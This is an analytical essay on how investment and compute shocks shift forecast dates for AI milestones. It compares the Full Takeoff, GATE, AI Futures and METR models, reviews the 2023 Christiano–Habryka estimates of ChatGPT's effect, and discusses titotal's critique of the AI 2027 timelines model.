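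This works only if growth returns to its old rate. If it stays higher until the milestone, D is the whole time to arrival, so the shift depends on how far away the milestone is, and the threshold E\* matters again. Whitfill and colleagues studied the opposite change, a lasting slowdown, using OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 rather than 2029. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, which need more effective compute, the delay is seven years. A lasting change in the growth rate therefore shifts arrival much more than a step does.

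### The January 2023 exchange about ChatGPT

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate its effect on AI timelines in a comment thread. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and that ChatGPT had sped up AI a lot.

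Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first thought this unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT went viral because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that many things had influenced AI investment, from the invention of the transformer to the decisions of Google's managers, and that if each had so large an effect, together they would explain far more variation than there was. He proposed asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

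Habryka explained how he reached the number. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. On these guesses, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that.

Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment. He was "probably happy to agree" that $10 billion was a 2% to 5% increase in Habryka's total. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. For the release as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

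Neither of them showed a calculation, but the formulas can test the guesses. At 2.6-fold growth:

| Shock | Guess in 2023 | What the formulas give |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more total investment | Christiano: 1–2 weeks | 8–19 days for a lasting step |
| The same, for one year | Christiano: under a week | 2–6 days just after it ends, an hour or less five years later |
| The release as a whole | Christiano: 1–4 weeks | Would take a lasting step of 2–8% |
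| The release as a whole | Habryka: 8–16 weeks | Would take a lasting step of 16–34% |

Christiano's first two guesses hold up well. His range of one to two weeks is slightly low at 2.6-fold growth and almost exactly right at 3.3-fold, where the step gives 6 to 15 days. He said his guess depended on several things, including how fast investment was growing, the shape of diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people. For a lasting step in every input, the growth rate of investment determines the size of the shift, and diminishing returns cancel out.

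Habryka got a larger number partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does. He guessed that each dollar would speed up timelines three to five times as much as an average one. That turns 2% to 5% into an effective step of 6% to 25%, which the formula converts into 3 to 12 weeks. The multiplier is sensible in principle, because it corrects for the difference between all AI spending and frontier research. But it came from his guess that AGI research speeds up timelines ten times as much per dollar as AI applications do, which he called random, with huge uncertainty.

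This leaves part of his 8 to 16 weeks unexplained. He attributed that part to further investment that the first $10 billion would bring in, and to a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. The formulas leave out the further investment because they assume that spending doesn't react. A one-in-twenty chance of an 80-week shift would add four weeks to the average, though a shift that large would require inputs to be permanently more than four times as high.

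Habryka's estimate also depends on investors permanently spending more each year than they otherwise would have. A one-time $10 billion isn't enough, because even with the multiplier at its highest, a 25% rise that lasted one year would shift the date by four weeks just after it ended, and by about six hours five years later.

Christiano's replaceability argument has a similar effect on his own numbers. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement three and a half months later, then the 5% rise in investment was a pulse lasting three and a half months, and the formula gives a shift of about two days at the end of the pulse and half an hour five years later. His estimate of one to four weeks is far larger. He thought ChatGPT had "other accelerating effects" besides the investment, and he may have thought that the delay could have been much longer.

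Another commenter in the thread thought Habryka's investment totals were too high, and doubted that the largest companies could usefully spend more than about $50 billion on AI together in 2023. Later investment data also point to the lower end of his range. Private AI investment in 2023 was $96 billion, close to the $100 billion he had guessed for start-ups and new organisations, and the largest data-centre companies had $154 billion in capital spending, much of it unrelated to AI. With a smaller total, the same $10 billion is a larger share. It is 6.7% of $150 billion, which gives a shift of 25 days, compared with 19 days for a total of $200 billion.

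In early February, after UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. In a footnote he later added to his post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and shortened timelines by a few days. This matches the formula for a period of faster growth, since progress that is 0.3% faster for three years gains 3.3 days.

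Both men made their guesses before the investment data for 2023 existed. New AI computing capacity grew about sixfold that year and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. If ChatGPT caused all of the difference, and nothing else would have, the formula for faster growth gives a shift of ln(6/2.5) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.96 years. That is an upper limit for a shock of this size, because it assumes that research staff rose in the same proportion, and the hiring data for 2023 show no such increase. If GPT-4 would have set off the same surge three and a half months later, the gap in computing power closed in spring 2024, and the shift for a milestone in 2032 is less than a day.

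## Choosing a simulator

The formulas for a step and a pulse assume that research input follows a fixed path. But AI already does part of the research, and investors spend more when AI earns more, so a shock can cause further changes that the formulas leave out. A simulator can include some of these changes.

In every simulator, the user supplies some quantities as yearly values and the program calculates the rest. A shock to a supplied quantity is easy to enter because the user only has to change the values. To shock a calculated quantity, the user has to alter the rule behind it or override the result. The four models below differ greatly in which quantities they calculate.

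### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the whole world economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions (formulas that calculate output from inputs), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function takes capital, labour, effective compute, the share of tasks AI has automated, and total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of how much output the economy gets from given inputs.

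All three formulas have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that a single parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits output, however plentiful the others are. For example, a laboratory with unlimited AI programmers but only ten people to choose experiments can speed up only by a limited amount.

At each time step, the program does the following:

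1. It calculates the world's output of goods and services.
2. It invests part of that output in capital and compute.
3. It uses the two research formulas to raise the FLOP that a dollar buys and the efficiency of software.
4. It works out the new effective compute and the size of the largest training run.
5. It looks up what share of tasks AI can do after a run of that size, separately for goods production and for research.
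6. It feeds the new capital, compute and automation into the next step.

Population growth and TFP follow preset paths. The main outputs are the date when AI could do all cognitive tasks and the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of them to all of them, with each task weighted by its share of 2020 economic output.

Davidson's team ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2045, close to the 2043 given in other accounts of the model. Among runs that reached that point before 2100, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of those tasks was 3.6 years. These results date from 2023 and are too old to use as a current baseline.

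An analyst can represent a funding surge by raising investment in compute for as long as the surge lasts. Software research has its own labour and compute inputs, so the analyst can also add staff or experiments without changing the largest training run. In the model, more research then improves software, which automates more tasks, raising output and leaving more to invest.

However, the model doesn't include competing labs, so it can't show whether one company's funding pushed another to spend more. Its 2023 values for compute growth and algorithmic progress also need replacing before it can give a sensible baseline.

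### GATE

Like Davidson's model, *GATE* links AI to the whole economy, but an imaginary planner makes the spending decisions. At each moment the planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories, and splits effective compute between training new models and running existing ones. The planner's goal is to maximize the value people get from consumption over all future years, with later consumption counting for less.

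Software efficiency follows a version of the software law, with money in place of staff and research compute:

S'/S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ) × (log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S₀)

I is spending on software research, φ plays the same role as β, and θ is a constant that sets the starting speed. The last part slows progress as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency, S_max. For example, if S_max is a million times the starting efficiency, S₀, then software that has become a thousand times as efficient is halfway there in orders of magnitude, and this part halves its growth rate. Hardware efficiency follows a law of the same form.

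Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, and the price of expanding the stock rises steeply when the planner expands it quickly.

In *GATE*, each year's allocation adds to the largest training run, so extra compute from a pulse stays in the total. The hand formulas return training compute to its old path as soon as the pulse ends. The difference is small when growth is fast. If the effective compute that goes into training grows 13-fold a year, a one-year 20% pulse leaves the total 18% higher at the end of that year and 1.4% higher a year later.

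*GATE* keeps automation at its initial level until effective compute reaches some fraction of the amount needed to automate every task. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. For example, if AI can initially do 10% of tasks, the climb begins at 10³² FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁶, then AI can do 55% of tasks at 10³⁴ FLOP.

The model includes an economic side to capture bottlenecks. If AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, the supply of human labour still limits the other half. With ρ at −1, the economy's total labour input doubles if the displaced workers leave the labour force, and quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* lets the user choose either extreme but nothing in between.

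With its median parameters, the model gives 2034 as the arrival date for AI that can do all tasks. A burst of enthusiasm is hard to simulate in the basic version, though, because the planner foresees the whole future and so learns nothing from a product launch. Two optional additions help. In one, the planner is uncertain how much compute automation needs and learns from what happens. In the other, the planner undervalues research, and an analyst could imitate enthusiasm by reducing the undervaluation for a year or two.

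The starting conditions can also bias the comparison. *GATE* infers the share of tasks AI can already do from the share of world income spent on computing. If an analyst represents a funding surge by raising today's spending and then recalibrates, the model starts with more capable AI, even if the surge was purely speculative. The analyst should calibrate once and use the same initial share of tasks in the runs with and without the surge.

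The model leaves out data, productivity growth from anything other than AI, and new kinds of work that might appear as AI takes over the old ones. It also leaves out races between companies, because a single planner decides everything.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and simulates the leading AI company instead of the world economy.

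The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In the second, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself.

The simulators all model the same loop. Human and AI programmers supply coding labour, which combines with research compute to produce experiments. Research taste determines how informative each experiment is. The results raise software efficiency and, after a new training run, produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding and chooses better experiments.

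Coding automation follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so AI passes 100% at a finite level of effective compute. A curve that leveled off at exactly 100% would never quite reach it, and the group thinks that AI will eventually do every coding task.

To find that level, the original version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one that extrapolates the leading company's revenue and one that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

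The group also published a simpler version of the uplift method, in which uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

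Today's uplift is uncertain, and the date moves with it:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

The first and last rows cover almost the whole range of opinion about how much AI helps programmers today, yet their dates differ by less than three years. The doubling time matters more. Anthropic's surveys suggest it is about 3.5 months, which would bring the middle row's date forward to November 2027, but respondents may overestimate how much AI helps them.

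The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update made the group's timelines slightly shorter. Another member reported that the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this overconfident and lowered his own figure to 60%. The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group hadn't previously made clear whether its dates allowed for one.

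An analyst can enter a shock by changing the model's yearly values for compute or human labour. The August version also explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs, partly so that the group could estimate the effect of a policy that takes compute away from AI development. The same simulation handles added compute. In this version, better algorithms make AI more capable only after a training run uses them, so a late burst of research has less effect than in the earlier version.

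The model has no feedback from the wider economy, so a product that earns billions brings in no new investment unless the user adds it. It also leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Its compute values date from December 2025, while its estimates of coding uplift date from summer 2026. An analyst studying a spending boom in 2026 should check that the baseline and the shock use data from the same date.

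### METR's model

Kwa wanted something that a reader could understand in full. METR's model has eight parameters and two equations. In the notation used so far, they are:

S'/S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ (C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. E_half is the effective compute at which f is one half. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to compute, and together they make up λ.

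In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI automates half the tasks, twice as many of the same staff can work on each remaining task. The second equation is the S-shaped curve that turns effective compute into automation.

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could automate in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
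| 1/v, where higher means slower automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers, L | Double each year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

For each run, Kwa draws the uncertain values at random, with those near the middle of a range more likely than those at the ends.

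To see how the equations interact over one simulated year, suppose AI can automate a third of research tasks at the start, v is 0.4, α is 0.225, ζ is 0.675 and β is 0.65, all within or implied by the ranges above. Software efficiency grows fivefold in the year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.

- The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises by a factor of 13^0.4, or 2.8, which takes f from 33% to 58%.
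- The number of researchers doubles, and they now cover 42% of the tasks instead of 67%, so each of those tasks has 3.2 times as many people.
- Research output rises by a factor of 3.2^0.225 × 2.6^0.675, or 2.47.
- Further gains are harder to find because software is already five times as efficient, which divides its growth rate by 5^0.65, or 2.85.

The continuous growth rate of software efficiency therefore falls from 1.61 to 1.40 a year, and software improves about 4-fold in the second year. Without the extra automation, the rate would have fallen to 1.26. More staff and chips offset most of the growing difficulty, and AI's help offsets some of the rest.

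Kwa made several assumptions that slow progress, including that AI never automates 100% of research and that unautomated tasks hold back progress as much as possible. The table compares the second assumption with the looser ones that CES formulas allow. It shows the largest possible speedup of labour when AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the rest. The AI Futures Model uses ρ = −2 for coding tasks, and *GATE* accepts any negative value, including −1.

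| Share of tasks automated | METR's assumption | ρ = −2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.8× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 32× | 100× |
| 99% | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |

The models give fairly similar results for today, when AI automates perhaps a third of research tasks, but differ enormously on the last few percent of tasks. Paired runs in different models are therefore more likely to give similar results for an early milestone than for one near full automation.

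METR's February 2026 note gives a median date around the middle or in the second half of 2032 for AI that can automate 99% of AI research. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

A user enters a shock by raising or lowering C or L by the chosen percentage in the chosen years. For example, a 20% rise in compute with no extra staff raises research output by 13% at the exponents used above, and immediately raises effective compute by 20%. The same C appears in both equations, so the model can't represent extra compute that goes only to experiments unless the user splits C into two series.

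As with *GATE*, the calibration can cancel part of the shock's effect. The program calculates the threshold E_half from the share of tasks that AI could automate in January 2026. If the run with the shock starts with 20% more compute and the program recalculates E_half, the threshold also rises by 20%. Using the same E_half in the runs with and without the shock avoids this.

METR's model leaves out research taste, so it can't show what happens after AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments. Kwa recommends it for dating milestones up to that point. The model also leaves out the wider economy, so investment stays on its set path even when research output has risen a thousandfold.

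### How the forecasts have held up

The Full Takeoff Model's forecast now looks far too late. Its median date for full automation is 2045, with 3.6 years between 20% and 100% automation, which puts 20% at around 2041. Kwa estimated that AI could already automate 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. The two figures cover different work, and AI research involves a lot of programming, which AI does unusually well, but that difference probably doesn't fully explain a fifteen-year gap.

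Most of the error came from the inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues say in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that correcting some key parameters moves the model's median from about 2040 to about 2030, which agrees with Crox's result. The model's structure may still be sound, but the corrected date of 2030 is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

*AI 2027* has the best-documented comparison with actual events. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress had been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027. The scenario was close on coding automation in early 2026 and nearly right that the best Chinese models would trail by about six months. It was wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid 2026 and that the public would be paying more attention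 to AI.

That is a good record for a month-by-month scenario, but the group graded its own predictions, dropped some earlier ones from the comparison, and used judgement to combine different measures into one "speed". A scenario can describe the next year well and still be wrong about the final stage, where feedback from AI matters most.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* timelines model had, mainly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's speedup of research. About three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier. Revisions this large suggest that any single date is quite uncertain, though it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives.

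METR's model is hard to test against the past because its main mechanism is the automation of research, and there was very little of that before 2025. *GATE* also dates from 2025, and most of its predictions are for the 2030s.

### titotal's criticism

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist writing as titotal, examines the code behind the *AI 2027* forecast. The model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineers at a leading company can do, but faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would do well on a research benchmark, then added time for the remaining gaps.

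titotal objected most to the shape of the curve in the simpler method. The forecasters gave about 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. They made each doubling 10% shorter and started from 4.5 months. The lengths of all the doublings, however many there are, then add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, wherever it starts.

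The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of ten working years (about 20,000 hours), one forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder. These times leave out any speedup from AI helping with research.

| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

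In the right-hand column, an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work would become a superhuman coder about eight months later than one that could do 15 minutes of work. A reader of the forecast ran nearly the same test on the published code and still got a median date of 2035.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI help at all, which makes no sense. And the data couldn't settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched well. For 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

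On the second method, titotal found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to the benchmark scores but that the simulation instead used dates they had entered by hand. titotal first said the write-up contained a falsehood, then withdrew that word after finding the entered dates in one of its tables, but still thought readers would get the wrong impression.

### What the forecasters changed

The 0.6 came from a bug. The program estimated how the AI research speedup grew from 1.1 at present to 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, it took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant it to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. With the bug fixed, the model no longer gives multipliers below one for the past.

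According to the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that correction alone moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They kept superexponential growth and thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI much better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that planning and correcting mistakes matter more in long tasks, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

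These arguments make it plausible that growth eventually speeds up, but they give little evidence about when, and the arrival date depends on that. The forecasters replied to the 15-nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because an AI that weak would be at an earlier and slower part of the curve. That is a fair answer, but the date still depends on the present doubling time and on how fast doublings shorten, and both are hard to measure.

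The AI Futures Model partly addresses the criticism. It represents AI's help with research in more detail and treats the shortening as uncertain, with a median of 8% per doubling. Since August 2026 it can also run without time horizons. The AI Futures Project now says that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, partly because nobody knows what task length to use as the target.

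titotal's point about curves still applies whenever the model uses time horizons. METR's note says that changing the rate at which doublings shorten or lengthen could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The complaint about too many parameters for too little data applies too, since there are now 33.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This is some reassurance, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The methods also share compute projections, so an error in them would move all three dates together.

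### Why a wrong date can still give a usable shift

A model whose arrival date is wrong by years may still give a useful estimate of a shift of a few weeks, depending on what caused the error. The shift is the lead in effective compute divided by the speed of progress at arrival, so the error affects the shift only if it changes one of those two quantities.

Suppose one forecaster expects the milestone in 2032 and another expects it in 2043, and they disagree only about how much effective compute it needs. Both use METR's path for compute, in which annual growth falls from about 1.95-fold in 2032 to about 1.65-fold in 2043. If staff grow at the same rate as compute, a lasting 5% increase in inputs brings the first date forward by 27 days and the second by 36. The shifts differ by only nine days although the dates are eleven years apart, and that difference comes from slower growth, not from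 the higher threshold itself.

The bug in the *AI 2027* model was a different kind of error, which made progress about 40% too fast halfway through the simulation. The research multiplier at that point was 3.06 when it should have been 1.87. The model averaged this multiplier with a compute term fixed at 1, so progress ran at 2.03 instead of 1.43. A lead in effective compute worth ten days would have come out as seven.

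A small pulse shifts the arrival date less when that date is later. Once the milestone is several years away, the shift is a day or less, so the error makes no practical difference.

This reassurance is weaker for models in which AI speeds up its own development, because an error in the baseline also changes how much research AI is doing when the shock arrives, which can change the date shift. The baseline also has to put the milestone after the shock, or the date shift is zero.

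### Matching the shock to the model

METR's model is the easiest place to start for a shock already expressed as a percentage of compute or staff, because one person can check every step. The AI Futures Model suits milestones that depend on research taste. Only the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* calculate how much further investment the first investment brings in. None of the four models tracks several laboratories, so the analyst must first estimate how money for a start-up or a trailing company changes the inputs of the whole field or its leading laboratory.

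| Kind of shock | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compute for all uses | Yes, by raising investment in compute | Only by overriding the planner | Yes, by changing the yearly values | Yes, by changing the yearly values |
| More compute for experiments only | Yes | Roughly, as money for software research | Yes | Only after splitting C in two |
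| More researchers | Yes | No, it counts research in dollars | Yes | Yes |
| A better algorithm found early | Yes, by raising S | Yes, by raising S | Yes, by raising S | Yes, by raising S |
| Investors become more optimistic | Roughly, by moving the "wake up" date | Yes, with the optional additions | Only as a change in compute | Only as a change in compute |
| Spending that rises as AI earns more | Yes | Yes | No | No |
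| Money for a new or trailing laboratory | No | No | No | No |

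## How investment and chip supply respond

A one-year rise in spending leaves a small lead in software, which fades within a few years if spending returns to its old path. But investors may spend more when AI is more capable, in which case the lead results in extra spending that helps it last. How long it lasts depends on how strongly spending responds to capability and how many extra chips the money buys.

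### Three ways to set spending

METR's model uses fixed paths for compute and staff, so AI that turns out 10% more capable than expected attracts no extra money. The investment elasticity (η) is the percentage by which AI spending rises above its baseline when effective compute is 1% above its baseline. It is zero in both METR's model and the AI Futures Model.

In the Full Takeoff Model, investors react at a single moment, the 6% "wake up" point. Davidson reasoned in his report for Open Philanthropy that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP well before it could do every task, while investment in 2023 was only tens of billions. He therefore assumed that spending speeds up once people notice. Human labour in software research grows 20% a year before wake-up and 25% a year after. Annual growth in the labour and equipment used in hardware research rises from 4% to 17%.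 World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Spending on that run stops outpacing the economy at about 1% of world GDP, and hardware research has a similar limit.

These rates are guesses based on loosely similar episodes, such as the wartime expansion of munitions production and the growth of American defence and space research after the Second World War. Davidson didn't model what would drive investment, such as AI companies reinvesting their revenue or impressive demonstrations attracting outside investors.

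If a shock brings wake-up forward by 30 days, hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of 4% for those 30 days, which leaves it 1.1% larger. That equals 23 days of growth at the new rate. Software labour gains only 6 days, because its growth hardly changes at wake-up. An earlier wake-up also raises the largest training run's share of the world's chips, but only until the share reaches its cap in both simulations, with and without the shock.

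The model needs new settings for 2026. Hyperscaler capital spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, faster than the 22% a year that Davidson expected for chip spending after wake-up. This year's total is $777 billion, about 0.7% of world GDP, although it covers much more than one training run. Investors have evidently woken up, so an analyst should put wake-up before the start of the simulation. After wake-up, capability affects spending mainly through GDP. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster.

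*GATE* has no such trigger, and its planner spends enormous sums unless constrained. Under the model, investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, a result that Epoch AI itself describes as dubious. The model's default for actual compute spending at the start of 2025 is $200 billion.

The steep cost of expanding the chip stock limits how much the planner invests. Two optional settings also limit investment, one for undervalued research and one for uncertainty about automation. By default, the first makes the planner count research spending at an eighth of its actual size when estimating what a little more spending would achieve.

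The uncertainty setting comes closest to how a surprising product might affect investors. Suppose the planner starts with five possible curves for automation that it considers equally likely. Only one reaches full automation, and the others level off earlier, so the planner gives full automation a 20% chance. If automation keeps rising as larger training runs pass the levels at which two of the curves would have flattened, three curves remain and the chance becomes 33%. Investment should then rise because the expected benefits are larger. A shock that brings those training runs forward also brings forward the revised estimate and the investment that follows.

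*GATE* therefore has no fixed η. An analyst can measure the η it implies by raising software efficiency 1% in a second run, then dividing the percentage change in spending by the percentage change in effective compute. This value may vary from year to year and could be zero or negative, since better software also lets the planner get the same results from fewer chips.

### When a lead lasts

A simple spending rule, which multiplies baseline spending by (E/E_baseline)^η, falls between METR's fixed path and *GATE*'s planner. Combining this rule with the software law shows when a lead fades and when it lasts. The derivation is new and unpublished. It assumes that the lead is small, that compute and research staff immediately rise by the same percentage as spending, and that AI's own contribution to research is the same in both runs.

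Suppose better algorithms put software 1% above its baseline.

1. Effective compute is 1% higher, so investors spend η% more.
2. The extra compute raises effective compute by another η%, which attracts a further η² percent of spending, and so on. The total lead in effective compute is 1 + η + η² + …, or 1/(1 − η) percent. Inputs are η/(1 − η) percent higher.
3. The extra inputs raise the growth rate of software by λη/(1 − η) percent.
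4. Software that is 1% better makes further gains harder to find, which lowers its growth rate by β percent.

If the fourth effect is larger than the third, the lead shrinks. Writing g_S for the yearly growth rate of software, the lead decays at the rate

g_S × (β − λη/(1 − η))

The lead fades if η is below β/(β + λ), stays the same if η equals that value, and grows if η is above it. When λ and β are both 1, the critical value is one half. Across METR's ranges for λ and β, it lies between 0.23 and 0.56.

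The table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which inputs grow 2.6-fold a year, λ = β = 1, and a 5% pulse lasts one year. The 5% includes any response from investors during that year.

| η | What happens to the software lead | Shift for a milestone just after the pulse | Shift for a milestone 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves every 9 months | 6 days | 1 hour |
| 0.2 | Halves every 12 months | 7 days | 5 hours |
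| 0.4 | Halves every 26 months | 10 days | 2 days |
| 0.5 | Stays the same | 12 days | 12 days |
| 0.6 | Doubles every 17 months | 14 days | About 5 months |

The last figure is rough because by then effective compute is more than twice its baseline and the shock is no longer small. But the jump from 12 days to five months shows how much the result depends on whether η is above or below its critical value.

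The growth rate of software affects how quickly a lead grows or fades, but not which of the two happens. With λ = 0.9, β = 0.65 and η = 0.2, a lead halves every 11 months if training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If efficiency doubles about every 9 months (a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year), the lead halves every 21 months.

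In steady growth, β/(β + λ) is also the share of growth in effective compute that comes from more inputs rather than better software. If capability alone determined spending, and spending alone determined compute and staff, nothing in the simulation would depend on the calendar date, and a world two weeks ahead would stay two weeks ahead. Leads fade when inputs would grow even without gains in capability, for example because chips get cheaper each year.

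Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give a more general condition that leads to the same threshold. Under their condition, AI progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs, if the strengths of its feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the loop through the economy, capability raises revenue, which buys more compute for training and research, and that compute raises capability. If capability means effective compute, research needs no inputs except those that revenue buys, and AI gives no direct help with research, the sum is η + ηλ/β. This exceeds 1 when η exceeds β/(β + λ).

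Their version assumes that investment rises 1% for every 1% rise in output, so η is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises 1%. They list η among the quantities that researchers would need to estimate. Their calibration leaves out the economic loops, partly because they expect these to be slower than the loops inside a laboratory.

Investor response also makes a lasting step more powerful. If a step of s comes from outside, and investors then react to the better AI that it produces, the eventual shift is

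date shift = ln(1+s) ÷ [g × (1 − η/η\*)]

where η\* is the critical value. With λ = β = 1, a 5% step that would move the date by 19 days under fixed spending moves it by 31 days when η is 0.2. This formula is easy to misuse. If an analyst reads the 5% off data recorded several years after the event, the figure already includes the response, and the right answer is 19 days.

### How many chips the money buys

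The simulation has so far assumed that 1% more spending buys 1% more compute. If factories can't easily make more chips, part of the extra money only raises prices. The price elasticity of supply (ε) is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises 1%. A 1% rise in spending buys ε/(1 + ε) percent more chips.

If ε is 1 and buyers raise their spending on chips from $100 billion to $110 billion, the price and the number of chips each rise 4.9%, since 1.049 × 1.049 is 1.10. About half of the extra money buys more computing power, and the other half goes to chip makers as higher prices.

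Limited supply shrinks both the original shock and the investors' response to it. In the formula for the decay of a lead, η × ε/(1 + ε) replaces η. The next table again uses 2.6-fold growth and λ = β = 1, and assumes that research staff are as hard to expand as chips. The third column leaves out the investors' response.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Extra chips from 1% more spending | Shift from a lasting 5% rise in spending | η needed for a lead to last |
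|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 4 days | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9 days | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.75% | 14 days | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1% | 19 days | 0.5 |

When supply is very tight, spending would have to rise 2.5% for each 1% rise in capability to keep a lead going.

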